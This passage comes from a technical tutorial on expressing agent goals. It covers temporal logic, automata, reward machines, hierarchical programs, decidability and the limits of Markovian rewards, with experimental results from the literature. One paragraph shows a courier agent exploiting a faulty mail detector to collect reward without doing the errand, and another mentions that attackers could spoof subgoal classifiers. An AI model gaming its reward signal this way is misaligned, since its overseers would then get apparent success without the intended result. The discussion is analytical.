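- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, where φ′ is the rewritten φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

We start from F(mail ∧ F office). At a step without "mail", the bracketed part becomes false and the original formula remains. At a step with only "mail", the result is F office ∨ F(mail ∧ F office), which simplifies to F office because any history that satisfies the second part also satisfies the first. After the delivery, "true" remains. These three remainders, F(mail ∧ F office), F office and "true", correspond exactly to "no mail", "carrying" and "delivered".

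Adding ¬office U mail, which forbids visiting the office before collecting the mail, creates a fourth remainder. If the courier enters cell 5 first, the combined formula permanently becomes "false", so the machine gets a memory state for failure that it never leaves.

When a finite history ends, the method checks whether the remaining formula is satisfied with no steps left. F office is not, because the visit never happened, but G ¬office is, because nothing violated it. The accepting states are the memory states whose remaining formulas pass this check. Rewriting a formula produces finitely many remaining formulas once we merge equivalent ones, although in the worst case their number is doubly exponential in the original formula's length.

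*LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, proposes translating many languages, including LTLf, regular expressions and parts of the agent programming language Golog, into a common format, the reward machine. The user assigns a reward to each formula. The translator turns each formula into an automaton, attaches the reward to every transition into an accepting state, and runs the automata side by side, adding up their rewards. Combining two automata with 3 and 4 states gives a machine with at most 12 states.

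This construction gives a reward of 1 whenever the history so far satisfies the formula. After the courier delivers the mail, F(mail ∧ F office) is true of every longer history, so the courier would receive 1 on every later step, wherever it went. Camacho and colleagues prevent repeated rewards in their example of a robot that fetches coffee by adding a clause requiring that, after getting the coffee, the robot is at the office only at the last step.

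### Histories without an end

An infinite history has no last step, so the rule "accept if the final memory state is accepting" doesn't apply to it. A guarantee formula like the courier's errand is satisfied if the machine reaches "delivered" at some point, and a safety formula is satisfied if the machine never reaches the failure state. Patrols need a different acceptance condition.

Rewriting the goal G F mail after each step gives a formula equivalent to G F mail, whether or not the courier is at the mail. The remaining formula is therefore equivalent for a courier that patrols for ever and one that never moves, so it cannot be used to tell which of them satisfies the goal.

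A Büchi automaton, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, solves this with a different acceptance rule. It accepts an infinite history if it visits accepting states infinitely often. For the patrol G F mail ∧ G F office, it needs only three states, "mail next", "office next" and "lap completed", of which only the last is accepting. The machine moves from "mail next" to "office next" when the courier reaches the mail, and then to "lap completed" when the courier reaches the office. One step later it returns to "mail next". The courier visits both ends infinitely often exactly when the machine enters "lap completed" infinitely often.

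Requiring a Büchi automaton to be deterministic limits the goals it can express. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G office, the goal of eventually staying in the office for ever. Suppose one did, and the courier stays in the office, cell 5. The automaton must eventually enter an accepting state, because staying there for ever satisfies the goal. As soon as it does, the courier steps out to cell 4, comes back, and waits for the automaton to enter an accepting state again. If the courier repeats this for ever, the automaton enters accepting states infinitely often and so accepts a history that violates the goal.

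One solution is a nondeterministic automaton that guesses when the courier starts staying in the office for good, and accepts if some guess works. Another is a deterministic automaton with the states "in the office" and "elsewhere" that accepts if it visits "elsewhere" only finitely often. Guessing is a problem when actions have random outcomes, because the right guess may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

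### What machines express and LTL does not

In automata theory, a language is a set of finite sequences, and here it is the set of histories that count as success. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages, the ones that regular expressions describe. Camacho and colleagues point out that LTLf can express only some of these languages. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions to LTLf, can express all of them.

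The traces in which p is true at every even step form a regular language that LTLf cannot express. A machine for this language needs three memory states. It starts in "even" and moves to "odd" if p is true or to "failed" if p is false. From "odd" it returns to "even" whatever happens. The corresponding regular expression repeats "p, then anything", with an optional p at the end. The care robot's pill schedule can be handled in the same way, with a ring of eight states instead of two.

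By a classical theorem, LTLf can express exactly the regular languages whose smallest automaton never cycles through two or more memory states when it reads the same sequence of inputs repeatedly. The even-step machine does cycle, because reading p repeatedly sends it from "even" to "odd" and back. In the courier's machine, repeating any sequence enough times leads to a state that further repetitions don't change.

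Reward machines have the same limit as automata. They can make the reward depend on the past only by sorting histories into finitely many regular languages. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how many times an event has happened, which requires external memory unless the count has an upper limit.

### Learning with a visible machine

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives each reward without seeing the rule that produced it. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since a programmer had to write the rule. Their methods give the agent the rule, written as a finite state machine.

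They build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in environment state s and memory state u, and acting well afterwards. After a step that earns r and leads to s′ and u′, the learner moves this estimate a fraction of the way towards

r + γ × (the largest estimate for any action in s′ and u′).

Plain Q-learning on the product updates one estimate per step, which is slow for the courier. If it moves left or right at random, it takes an average of 34 moves to earn its first reward: 14 to find the mail and 20 more to reach the office.

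The learner can use one real step to update its estimates for every memory state, because the machine specifies what that step would have done in each of them. Suppose the courier steps from cell 4 to cell 5 without mail. It earns nothing, but according to the machine, the same step with mail would have earned a reward of 1 and changed the memory state to "delivered". With these updates, a courier that moves at random learns where the reward is on its first arrival in cell 5, after 14 moves on average instead of 34.

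The 2018 version of this method keeps a separate set of estimates for each memory state, and the 2020 version, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), keeps all the estimates together. When the estimates are stored in a table, the two versions are identical and converge to an optimal policy, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The replayed steps are as good as real ones because the probability of moving from s to s′ doesn't depend on the machine's memory state.

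**Automatic reward shaping.** Reward shaping gives the learner small rewards during the task so that it doesn't have to wait until the end. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Camacho and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next event. They then find the value of each memory state and use the negative of that value as Φ.

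For the courier's machine, the values are 0.9 for "no mail", 1 for "carrying" and 0 for "delivered", so Φ is −0.9, −1 and 0. Each step that stays in "no mail" then earns an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and each step that stays in "carrying" earns an extra 0.1. Collecting the mail earns nothing extra, and delivering it earns an extra 1. Over an infinite history, the discounted extras add up to 0.9 whatever the courier does, so the 0.09 a step for doing nothing gives an idle courier no advantage. A courier that never collects the mail earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in total. One that walks LLRRRR earns 0.59 + 0.9 = 1.49, so it still leads by 0.59.

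**Splitting the task at machine transitions.** In the third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the agent learns a separate policy for each transition between memory states, such as "get the mail" and "reach the office with it". A higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt next. The short tasks are easier to learn, but the agent trains each policy to finish its own part as fast as possible, even if that makes the next part longer. For example, a courier in a longer corridor might have the office four cells to its right, one mailbox one cell to its left, and another mailbox two cells to its right. The policy for getting the mail goes left because that mailbox is closer, and the errand takes six moves. Using the mailbox on the right would take four.

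### The experiments of 2018 and 2020

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested these ideas in three simulated worlds. The first was an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee without stepping on decorations. The second, a grid based on the game Minecraft, had ten tasks, which involved collecting materials and building things. The third was a "water world" of moving coloured balls, which the agent had to touch in certain orders. Positions and speeds in the water world are continuous, so the agent there used a neural network instead of a table.

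The 2018 experiments compared replay with plain Q-learning and two hierarchical methods, using 30 runs in the office and three runs on each of ten random Minecraft-like maps. In both grids, replay learned about as fast as the hierarchical methods but found better policies, because the hierarchical methods converged to suboptimal ones. Plain Q-learning didn't find an optimal policy for the office in the training time allowed. Replay also did best in the water world, though no theorem guarantees this.

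The 2020 paper repeated these tests with more runs and added a simulated robot with six joints, the "half-cheetah". In one task the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Averaged over 20 runs, it completed nine laps when trained by replay and about six when trained by splitting. The robot trained by splitting ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the one trained by replay learned to brake before turning. The standard method did no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

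Toro Icarte and colleagues then designed a task to favour splitting. The robot only had to run past a series of markers, and it earned its reward at the last one. With splitting, it reached the last marker in under 90 steps. Replay needed 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, because imagining a different memory state rarely turned an unrewarded step into a rewarded one.

Reward shaping helped less consistently. It improved plain Q-learning and replay in the grids but worsened every method's results in the water world when one network learned all ten tasks. In 30 runs per world, Camacho and colleagues also found that shaping improved replay in both grids but not in the water world. They had no explanation for this.

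These comparisons count steps in the environment. Replay and splitting also do more calculation at each step, so the picture changes when we compare average running times:

| Experiment | Standard method | Replay | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
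| Half-cheetah, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The extra calculation is worthwhile when each step takes a lot of time or resources, as with a physical robot, or when the standard method would hardly ever find a reward. It may not be worthwhile for an easy task in a fast simulator.

### Where the event labels come from

Every result so far depends on a labelling function that correctly identifies when the agent is at the mail or the office. In a grid, this function takes a few lines of code. A robot with a camera needs a detector, which can be wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that assuming perfect detectors is unrealistic for many real problems, and that it is unclear which memory state the machine should enter when a detector might be wrong.

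An agent can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, even when the machine describes the errand perfectly. Suppose a poster of an envelope hangs in cell 4 and sets off the courier's mail detector. The machine switches to "carrying" there, and the courier gets its reward when it walks into the office empty-handed. RR is worth 0.9 and the real errand only 0.59, so a courier that maximises the machine's reward will never fetch the mail. Going right is still the better choice if each visit to cell 4 sets off the detector independently with a probability above about 27%.

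Some recent work learns the detectors from data. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on recorded histories in which each step has the correct labels. For any new reward machine that uses those labels, the agent runs the machine on the classifier's output and learns from the resulting rewards, without ever seeing the true ones. The idea is that a few basic labels are much easier to learn from examples than the meaning of every possible task.

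They tested this in GeoGrid, an image-based grid of coloured triangles and circles, and DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The GeoGrid data consisted of 5,000 histories of random moves. For DrawerWorld, they steered the arm by hand to record 350 histories, none of which involved deliberately handling more than one box. The table gives scores under the true labels, with the agent's scores averaged over five training runs:

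| Task | Average in the data | Best in the data | Trained agent | Trained without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that tour as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects in colour order | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Visit three colours, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
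| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which never happened in the data. A network trained to predict the rewards of whole tasks did badly. In DrawerWorld, its agent collected high rewards by the network's predictions but almost none by the true labels, much like the courier with the poster.

The last column shows that good labels alone were not enough for the robot arm, which almost never lifts a box by chance. Li and colleagues therefore also learn how close the agent is to making each label true or false, and combine these estimates to shape the rewards. For "A and B", they take the smaller of the two estimates, which can be far too optimistic. In cell 3, the courier is two moves from the mail and two from the office, so the estimate for being at both at once would be 0.9, although this is impossible. Such errors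 in Φ don't change which policies are optimal as long as the shaping follows the standard formula. However, Li and colleagues left out the formula's discount factor because this worked much better, and so lost part of the theoretical guarantee.

This reply to the objection moves the work from programming detectors to labelling examples. In both test worlds, a hand-written function labelled the training data, but a real kitchen or warehouse wouldn't have such a function. Li and colleagues suggest using human annotators instead. They also warn that a classifier that mislabels can still lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could make it falsely indicate that the agent has reached a subgoal.

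In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) instead remove the separate labelling function and give the machine's transitions formulas that test the agent's observations directly. They report the same results as existing reward machine methods. For the courier, the formula "position = 1" could replace the label "mail". This suits observations made up of meaningful numbers, but it would be very hard to write a short formula that recognises an envelope from camera pixels.

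Noise can affect the rewards as well as the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes reward machines that give random rewards and presents a method for learning them from the agent's experience. This helps when the reward for a delivery varies, but not when the detector is wrong about whether a delivery took place.

Writing the machine may soon be the easier part of the job. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to turn English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks into reward machines, five times per task. All of o3's machines were correct. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, for which their own machine has 10 memory states and 18 transitions. Each failed attempt had a single wrong transition, which changed the goal.

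## Goals written as programs with sub-processes

A reward machine lists every stage of a task as a separate memory state. Programmers usually organise a long task by splitting it into sub-processes. A sub-process is a named procedure that another procedure calls and that hands control back when it ends. The courier's errand has two:

```
errand:   call fetch, then call deliver
fetch:    until in cell 1, choose L or R
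deliver:  until in cell 5, choose L or R
```

In work on goals, the word "program" covers three different things. A scoring program reads a history and returns a number. For the errand, it returns 1 if the courier delivers the mail and 0 if it doesn't. A partial program, such as the one above, limits what the agent may do but leaves some choices open. A controller, such as the list LLRRRR, fixes every action.

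The differences matter if, for example, the first move fails and the courier stays in cell 3. The controller still makes the remaining moves, LRRRR, which take the courier to cell 2 and then to the office without any mail. Under the partial program, fetch keeps running until the courier is in cell 1. The scoring program doesn't affect the moves, but it returns 0 for the failed walk.

Only the scoring program is a utility specification in the strict sense, because it gives a value to every history, including those the agent never produces. The partial program allows a courier to wander for a thousand moves before it finds the mail, and ranking that below a direct walk requires a separate reward function. The controller doesn't show whether the agent moved LLRRRR to get the mail or for the sake of moving, which is a difficulty for methods such as ROTE that infer such programs from behaviour.

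### Games as scoring programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied whether "reward-producing programs", which map an agent's behaviour to a score, can represent the goals that ordinary people invent. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and each made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers excluded 22 submissions, most of which broke the rules, duplicated another game or were unclear. They translated the remaining 98 by hand from English into a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for this purpose.

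Every program in the language has gameplay preferences, which describe patterns of events, and scoring rules, which turn those patterns into a number. It can also state how to prepare the room and when the game ends. The preferences use a few time operators. "Once" requires a condition to hold in one state, "hold" requires it in every state until the next condition is met, and "then" joins such requirements without gaps. A throw, for example, is a state in which the player holds a ball, then a stretch in which the ball moves and the player doesn't hold it, then a state in which the ball is still. The courier's delivery would be:

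```
(then (once (mail))
      (hold (not (office)))
      (once (office)))
```

A scoring rule that checks whether the courier ever picked up the mail and then reached the office gives the same 0 or 1 as F(mail ∧ F office). Counting every delivery rewards repeated errands. Scoring 10 × (deliveries) − (total time) also rewards speed, so a courier that makes one delivery in six moves scores 4, and one that takes eight moves scores 2.

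Davidson and colleagues translate their language's time operators into LTL. The language mainly adds to LTL counting, arithmetic and variables that stand for objects, as in "some ball". An interpreter scores a recorded history by turning the program into a state machine modelled on reward machines and running that machine through the history.

Because the games were written as programs, Davidson and colleagues could count how often people used the same parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, they found 126 distinct structures, each consisting of a time operator and its condition. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences. The most common, an object moving while the player doesn't hold it, appeared 62 times. Half of the structures appeared only once. These counts fit the idea that people build new goals largely from familiar pieces, but Davidson and colleagues designed the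 language around these same games, which may have made the games look more alike. Each person also contributed only one game, so the counts can't show whether individuals reuse their own pieces.

### Generated games and how people rated them

Davidson and colleagues then built a system that invents games. They first made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random piece of its program with a new one generated from the grammar. They used these 100,352 copies to train a fitness function, a weighted sum of 89 program features, to score the originals above the copies. An evolutionary search then mutated and recombined programs. It kept the fittest program it found in each of 2,000 niches, which differ mainly in the kinds of throwing, stacking and sorting involved. Human games occupy only 47 of these niches.

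Half of the 2,000 generated programs had a higher fitness than the median human game, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the search was maximising fitness. A better check is whether anyone could play them. For 1,515 of the programs, every component occurred at least once in 382 recordings of people using the room. When the fitness function lacked two features that estimate physical feasibility, this number fell to 584.

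Some of the generated games made little sense as a whole. In one, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for each ball that stays there, so a player who wanted a high score would never throw a ball at the bin.

In the journal version (2025), 100 new participants rated three groups of games on five-point scales: human games, generated games from the same niches ("matched"), and generated games from niches without a human game ("unmatched"). The table shows the estimated differences between the groups on the statistical model's scale, not the five-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

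| Attribute | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched | Matched minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04* | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.88* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* | 0.76* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* | 1.20* |

The raters didn't distinguish matched games from human ones, but that doesn't prove the two are equally good. The standard errors are about 0.3, so the true difference in human-likeness could still be as large as about 0.7, half the difference between human and unmatched games. The raters also often disagreed with one another. They read English descriptions that GPT-4 had produced from the programs for all the games, including the human ones, which may have hidden some differences in style.

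The generator therefore works well near goals people have already thought of and less well further from them. Davidson and colleagues also say it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. In a follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025), they study human-created goals in a physics game.

### Programs that leave choices open

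Partial programs have a longer history and are meant to make planning or learning easier. Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell introduced hierarchical abstract machines (HAMs) in 1997. A HAM has four types of state. An action state performs an action, a call state starts another machine as a sub-process, a choice state leaves the next step open, and a stop state returns control to the caller. The errand program at the start of this section is easy to write as a HAM, with a choice state inside each sub-process.

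The agent only has to learn what to do at the choice states. Fetch offers a choice in cells 2 to 5 and deliver in cells 1 to 4, so the courier has eight decisions to learn. It doesn't need a separate bit to remember whether it has the mail, because it can learn to go left from cell 3 during fetch and right from cell 3 during deliver. Parr and Russell proved that the choice states form a decision process of their own, and that solving it gives the best policy the HAM allows.

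A more restrictive program leaves the agent less to learn. If deliver is just "until in cell 5, press R", four decisions remain. But the agent then can't learn to correct the programmer's mistakes. In a building where the office is to the left of the mail, an agent running this version of deliver would never reach the office, whatever the reward function.

ALisp, which David Andre and Russell described in 2002, adds choice points to Lisp, a full programming language, so sub-processes can take arguments. A single procedure, go-to(cell), can replace both fetch and deliver. The errand calls go-to(1) and then go-to(5). At a choice point, the agent can learn to act differently depending on the argument, the program's other variables and which procedures are waiting for the current one to finish.

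Golog, a language that Hector Levesque and colleagues presented in 1997, comes from logic. According to Fritz and McIlraith, in *Decision-Theoretic GOLOG with Qualitative Preferences*, its programs combine basic actions with sequences, tests, conditionals, procedures, and open choices of an action, an argument or a number of repetitions. In a simplified notation, the errand is:

```
(L | R)* ; mail? ; (L | R)* ; office?
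```

The bar marks a choice, the star allows any number of repetitions, and the question mark is a test that must succeed. Given a logical description of what each action does, an interpreter searches for a sequence of actions that passes every test. The only six-move sequence it can find is LLRRRR. This Golog program is close to a yes-or-no goal, because the histories it permits are exactly those in which the courier collects the mail and finishes in the office.

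In 2000, Craig Boutilier and colleagues extended Golog to actions with random outcomes and to numerical rewards. The interpreter for their version, DTGolog, makes each choice the program leaves open by comparing expected utilities. Fritz and McIlraith describe DTGolog as a way to advise a planner that maximises expected utility. In their example, a traveller needs flights from Toronto to Edinburgh and a hotel. With all dates and airports open, there are more than 4.8 trillion possible flights. A short procedure that fixes the cities and allows three departure and three return dates leaves about 4,500 combinations of flight and hotel room.

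In this example, the main procedure leaves out much of what Fiona wants. It contains her dates and destination, but action costs represent what she pays, and a reward function gives 200 for being in Edinburgh outside her working days. Fritz and McIlraith also translate wishes such as "never be at London Heathrow" from temporal logic into small Golog programs that run alongside the main one.

### When the best parts make a worse whole

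Splitting a task raises the question of what each sub-process should optimise. As in the earlier example with two mailboxes, the fastest way to fetch the mail can make the whole errand longer. The office there is four cells to the courier's right:

| Mailbox | Moves in fetch | Moves in deliver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell to the left | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Two cells to the right | 2 | 2 | 4 |

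Thomas Dietterich named two standards for judging a policy. A policy is recursively optimal if each sub-process reaches its own sub-goal as well as possible, given how the sub-processes it calls behave. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that the program permits does better on the whole task. In the courier example, the recursively optimal policy takes six moves and the hierarchically optimal one takes four. A policy can meet either standard and still be poor if the program is poor. If the program let the courier move only left during fetch, the six-move policy would be hierarchically optimal too.

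Recursive optimality is still attractive because the agent can learn fetch once and use it everywhere. Under hierarchical optimality, the right choice inside fetch depends on what the caller does next. If the next task is to sort the mail on the spot, the nearer mailbox is better.

ALisp splits the value of each choice into three parts: the reward for the action itself, the reward during the rest of the sub-process, and the reward after the sub-process ends. If a courier receives a reward of −1 per move, a first move towards the nearer of two mailboxes has a value of −1 + 0 − 5 = −6, and a first move towards the other has a value of −1 − 1 − 2 = −4. Without the third part, the values are −1 and −2, so the courier goes to the nearer mailbox despite its lower total.

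The third part can often be summarised in a few numbers. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies decision processes whose components call one another, and replaces the record of unfinished calls with a value for each exit from a component. Fetch has two exits here. Ending at the nearer mailbox leaves 5 more moves, and ending at the farther one leaves 2. Fetch can make the right choice from those two numbers, without any other information about the caller. A designer can get a similar effect by giving fetch a bonus worth more than one move for ending at the farther mailbox, but has to notice the problem first.

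### What nested calls add

Calls to sub-processes can make a goal much shorter to write without expanding the range of goals that can be expressed. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one reward machine call another but forbid any machine to call itself, directly or through others. They prove that every such hierarchy is equivalent to a single flat machine, which can be exponentially larger.

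If machine M₀ runs the errand once, M₁ calls M₀ twice, M₂ calls M₁ twice, and so on, then M₁₀ requires 1,024 errands. The eleven machines have three memory states each, 33 in total, while a flat machine for the same goal needs 2,049. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that an agent could learn some hierarchies from its own experience when learning the equivalent flat machine was not feasible.

Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, does add something new. Consider the goal "return as many items as you took", where the courier first takes any number of items and then returns them:

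```
collect:  take an item
          either call collect or turn round
          return an item
```

Each call takes one item and later returns one, so the numbers of items taken and returned always match. To run this program, a computer needs a stack, a list from which it can only remove the most recently added entry. After the courier has taken 50 items, the stack holds 50 unfinished calls.

No finite state machine can check the goal that a courier take any number of items and later return the same number. Suppose a machine with n memory states could. The courier might take anywhere from 0 to n items, which gives n + 1 possibilities, so at least two different numbers, i and j, lead to the same memory state. If the courier then returns i items, the machine must produce the same result in both cases, although the goal is met only if the courier took i items. A finite machine is enough if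 the number of items is limited, but a limit of 100 items requires about 200 memory states.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same goal to show what reward machines can't do. The agent sees the letter A some number of times, then visits B, and must then visit C exactly as often as it saw A. A counting reward automaton is a finite machine with one or more counters, which it can add to, subtract from and check for zero. For this task, it adds 1 at every A and subtracts 1 at every C, and it needs only two memory states besides the final one. In *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024), numbers affect the size of the reward, for instance through the distance to a target, but they don't control the transitions, so such a machine still can't count without limit.

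Because a counter stores a number but not an order, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives a finite machine a stack instead. At each step, the machine reads the event labels and the top symbol of the stack, changes its memory state, replaces the top symbol with zero or more new ones, and returns a reward. In the paper's main example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and leave by exactly the path it came in on. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. If the moves were up, right, up, the top symbol is "up", so the first move back must be down. The machine then removes that symbol, which leaves "right" on top, so the next move must be left. This continues until the agent is out.

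Pushdown reward machines can express more than automata with one counter but less than automata with two. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, because a counter can encode a stack's contents as one very large number.

The extra memory makes learning harder, since the agent's policy may depend on everything in the stack. With four directions and up to ten moves on the stack, there are 1,398,101 possible contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that depend only on the top k symbols. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the way back, so k = 1 is enough and there are five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. This works only if the symbols further down make no difference to the best action, which Varricchione and colleagues give a way to check when the length of an episode is limited.

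### Programs that never finish and goals nobody can compare

A scoring program in an unrestricted language might never return a score. Suppose a program returns 1 if the courier completes the errand. Otherwise, it searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and returns 0 if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether RRRRRR, which doesn't complete the errand, has a utility of 0 or no utility at all. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

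Requiring every program to stop doesn't solve the problem of telling whether two programs express the same goal. Take any program Q and write a new scoring program that does the following with a history of n steps:

1. Run Q for n steps.
2. If Q has finished by then, return 0.
3. Otherwise, return 1 if the history completes the errand and 0 if it doesn't.

This program always returns a score. If Q never finishes, the program gives every history the same score as the ordinary errand program does. If Q finishes after a million steps, the two programs give different scores to every history that completes the errand and is longer than a million steps. An algorithm that could determine whether two scoring programs always give the same scores could therefore also determine whether any program Q ever finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

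We can easily check whether two finite machines express the same goal. We start both in their initial states, feed them the same inputs, and list every pair of memory states they can reach together. This list is finite, and the goals differ exactly when one machine accepts and the other rejects in some pair on it. For reward machines, we instead check whether the two machines can give different rewards for the same input in any pair on the list.

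Between these extremes, several restrictions make one or both questions decidable:

| Type of program | Can an algorithm tell whether it stops? | Can an algorithm tell whether two express the same goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite machine | Always stops | Yes |
| Finite machines that call one another without recursion | Always stops | Yes, by flattening them first |
| Recursive finite machines with a maximum stack size | Yes | Yes |
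| Deterministic machine with an unlimited stack | Yes | Yes, for yes-or-no goals |
| General program in which every loop has a limit set in advance | Always stops | No |
| Unrestricted program | No | No |

*Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge* (2019) adds recursive procedure calls to planning problems but fixes a maximum stack size, so the problem stays finite. Bester and colleagues instead fix the maximum length of a history. If the automaton makes one transition per move, no counter can exceed that length times the most that one transition can add. A maximum length also makes it possible to compare any two programs that always stop, by running both on every history, though a courier with 20 moves already has over a million histories.

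Géraud Sénizergues proved the result for deterministic machines with an unlimited stack in 1997, after the problem had been open for decades. Nobody knows an efficient general method. A closely related question is undecidable: no algorithm can always tell whether every history that satisfies one such goal also satisfies another. A designer therefore can't rely on an automatic check that a new goal is at least as strict as the old one.

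Arithmetic can also make it impossible to write an algorithm that decides whether any two goals are equivalent. The language of Davidson and colleagues has no loops or recursive procedures, and its interpreter works through a finite history. But its scoring rules can count events without limit, multiply and subtract the counts, and test whether the results are equal. A game could therefore give a point only if the counts solve a particular polynomial equation. That game is equivalent to one that never gives points exactly when the equation has no solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

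None of the 98 participants invented a game like that, and for ordinary goals there are practical substitutes for a general algorithm. Davidson and colleagues compared generated games with human ones by running the programs on recordings of play. If two programs score the same recording differently, their goals differ, but matching scores on any number of recordings cannot prove that the goals are the same.

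## What each representation can say that a reward or utility function cannot

Formulas, machines and programs can all express the courier's errand, but no Markovian reward on the five cells can. Every specification considered here ranks policies from best to worst by expected reward, satisfaction probability or some other measure, and notations are usually compared by which rankings they can produce. Notation A is at least as expressive as notation B if, in every environment, A can produce every ranking that B can. A is more expressive than B if, in addition, there is some environment where A can produce a ranking that B can't.

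Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why it matters how a specification ranks imperfect policies, and not just whether a notation can make the desired policy optimal. A reward can make any stationary deterministic policy optimal by giving 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But in a complex environment, training rarely finds an optimal policy and usually produces an imperfect one.

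### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markovian reward. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy does worse
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of histories of a fixed length, for example one that favours reaching a goal safely within 30 steps or a halfway point within 20

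For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. One of their examples resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". Suppose a courier shuttles for ever between two rooms and can take the lift or the stairs in each direction. The designer wants it to use the lift one way and the stairs the other, and doesn't mind which direction gets which.

Two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable, lift–stairs and stairs–lift. Together, they use the lift once and the stairs once in each direction, as do the two unacceptable policies, lift–lift and stairs–stairs. Both pairs therefore have the same total value under any Markovian reward, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. A reward machine can express the task by storing the last route and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next route differs. In LTL, the task is G(lift → X stairs)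 ∧ G(stairs → X lift).

Even when no reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal, a reward can sometimes rank them all above the rest. If the designer wants the lift used in at least one direction, three policies are acceptable, and any reward that makes all three optimal makes stairs–stairs optimal too. But a reward of 1 per lift ride ranks all three above stairs–stairs, with lift–lift first. Abel and colleagues treat such a ranking as a separate, weaker way to express a task.

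They also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies it has four steps:

1. Calculate the discounted number of times that each acceptable policy visits each state.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Each policy's value is a weighted sum of them, so "these policies are equally good" is a linear equation, and "this policy is better than that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality.
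4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, the rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markovian reward does.

With 20 states and two actions, each acceptable policy has only 20 neighbours in the fringe, although there are over a million deterministic policies.

For the lift and stairs, let x be the value added by taking the lift instead of the stairs on the way out, and y the value added by doing so on the way back. If stairs–stairs is worth 0, then lift–stairs is worth x, stairs–lift is worth y, and lift–lift is worth x + y. The acceptable policies, lift–stairs and stairs–lift, must have equal value, so x = y. They must beat stairs–stairs by at least ε, so x ≥ ε. They must also beat lift–lift by at least ε, so x ≥ x + y + ε, or y ≤ −ε. All three conditions can hold only if ε is 0 or less, so the procedure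 reports that no reward exists.

The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes a list of policies or comparisons, which can be enormous. It also requires rewards that can take any value, and Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a finite set of permitted rewards is NP-hard. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

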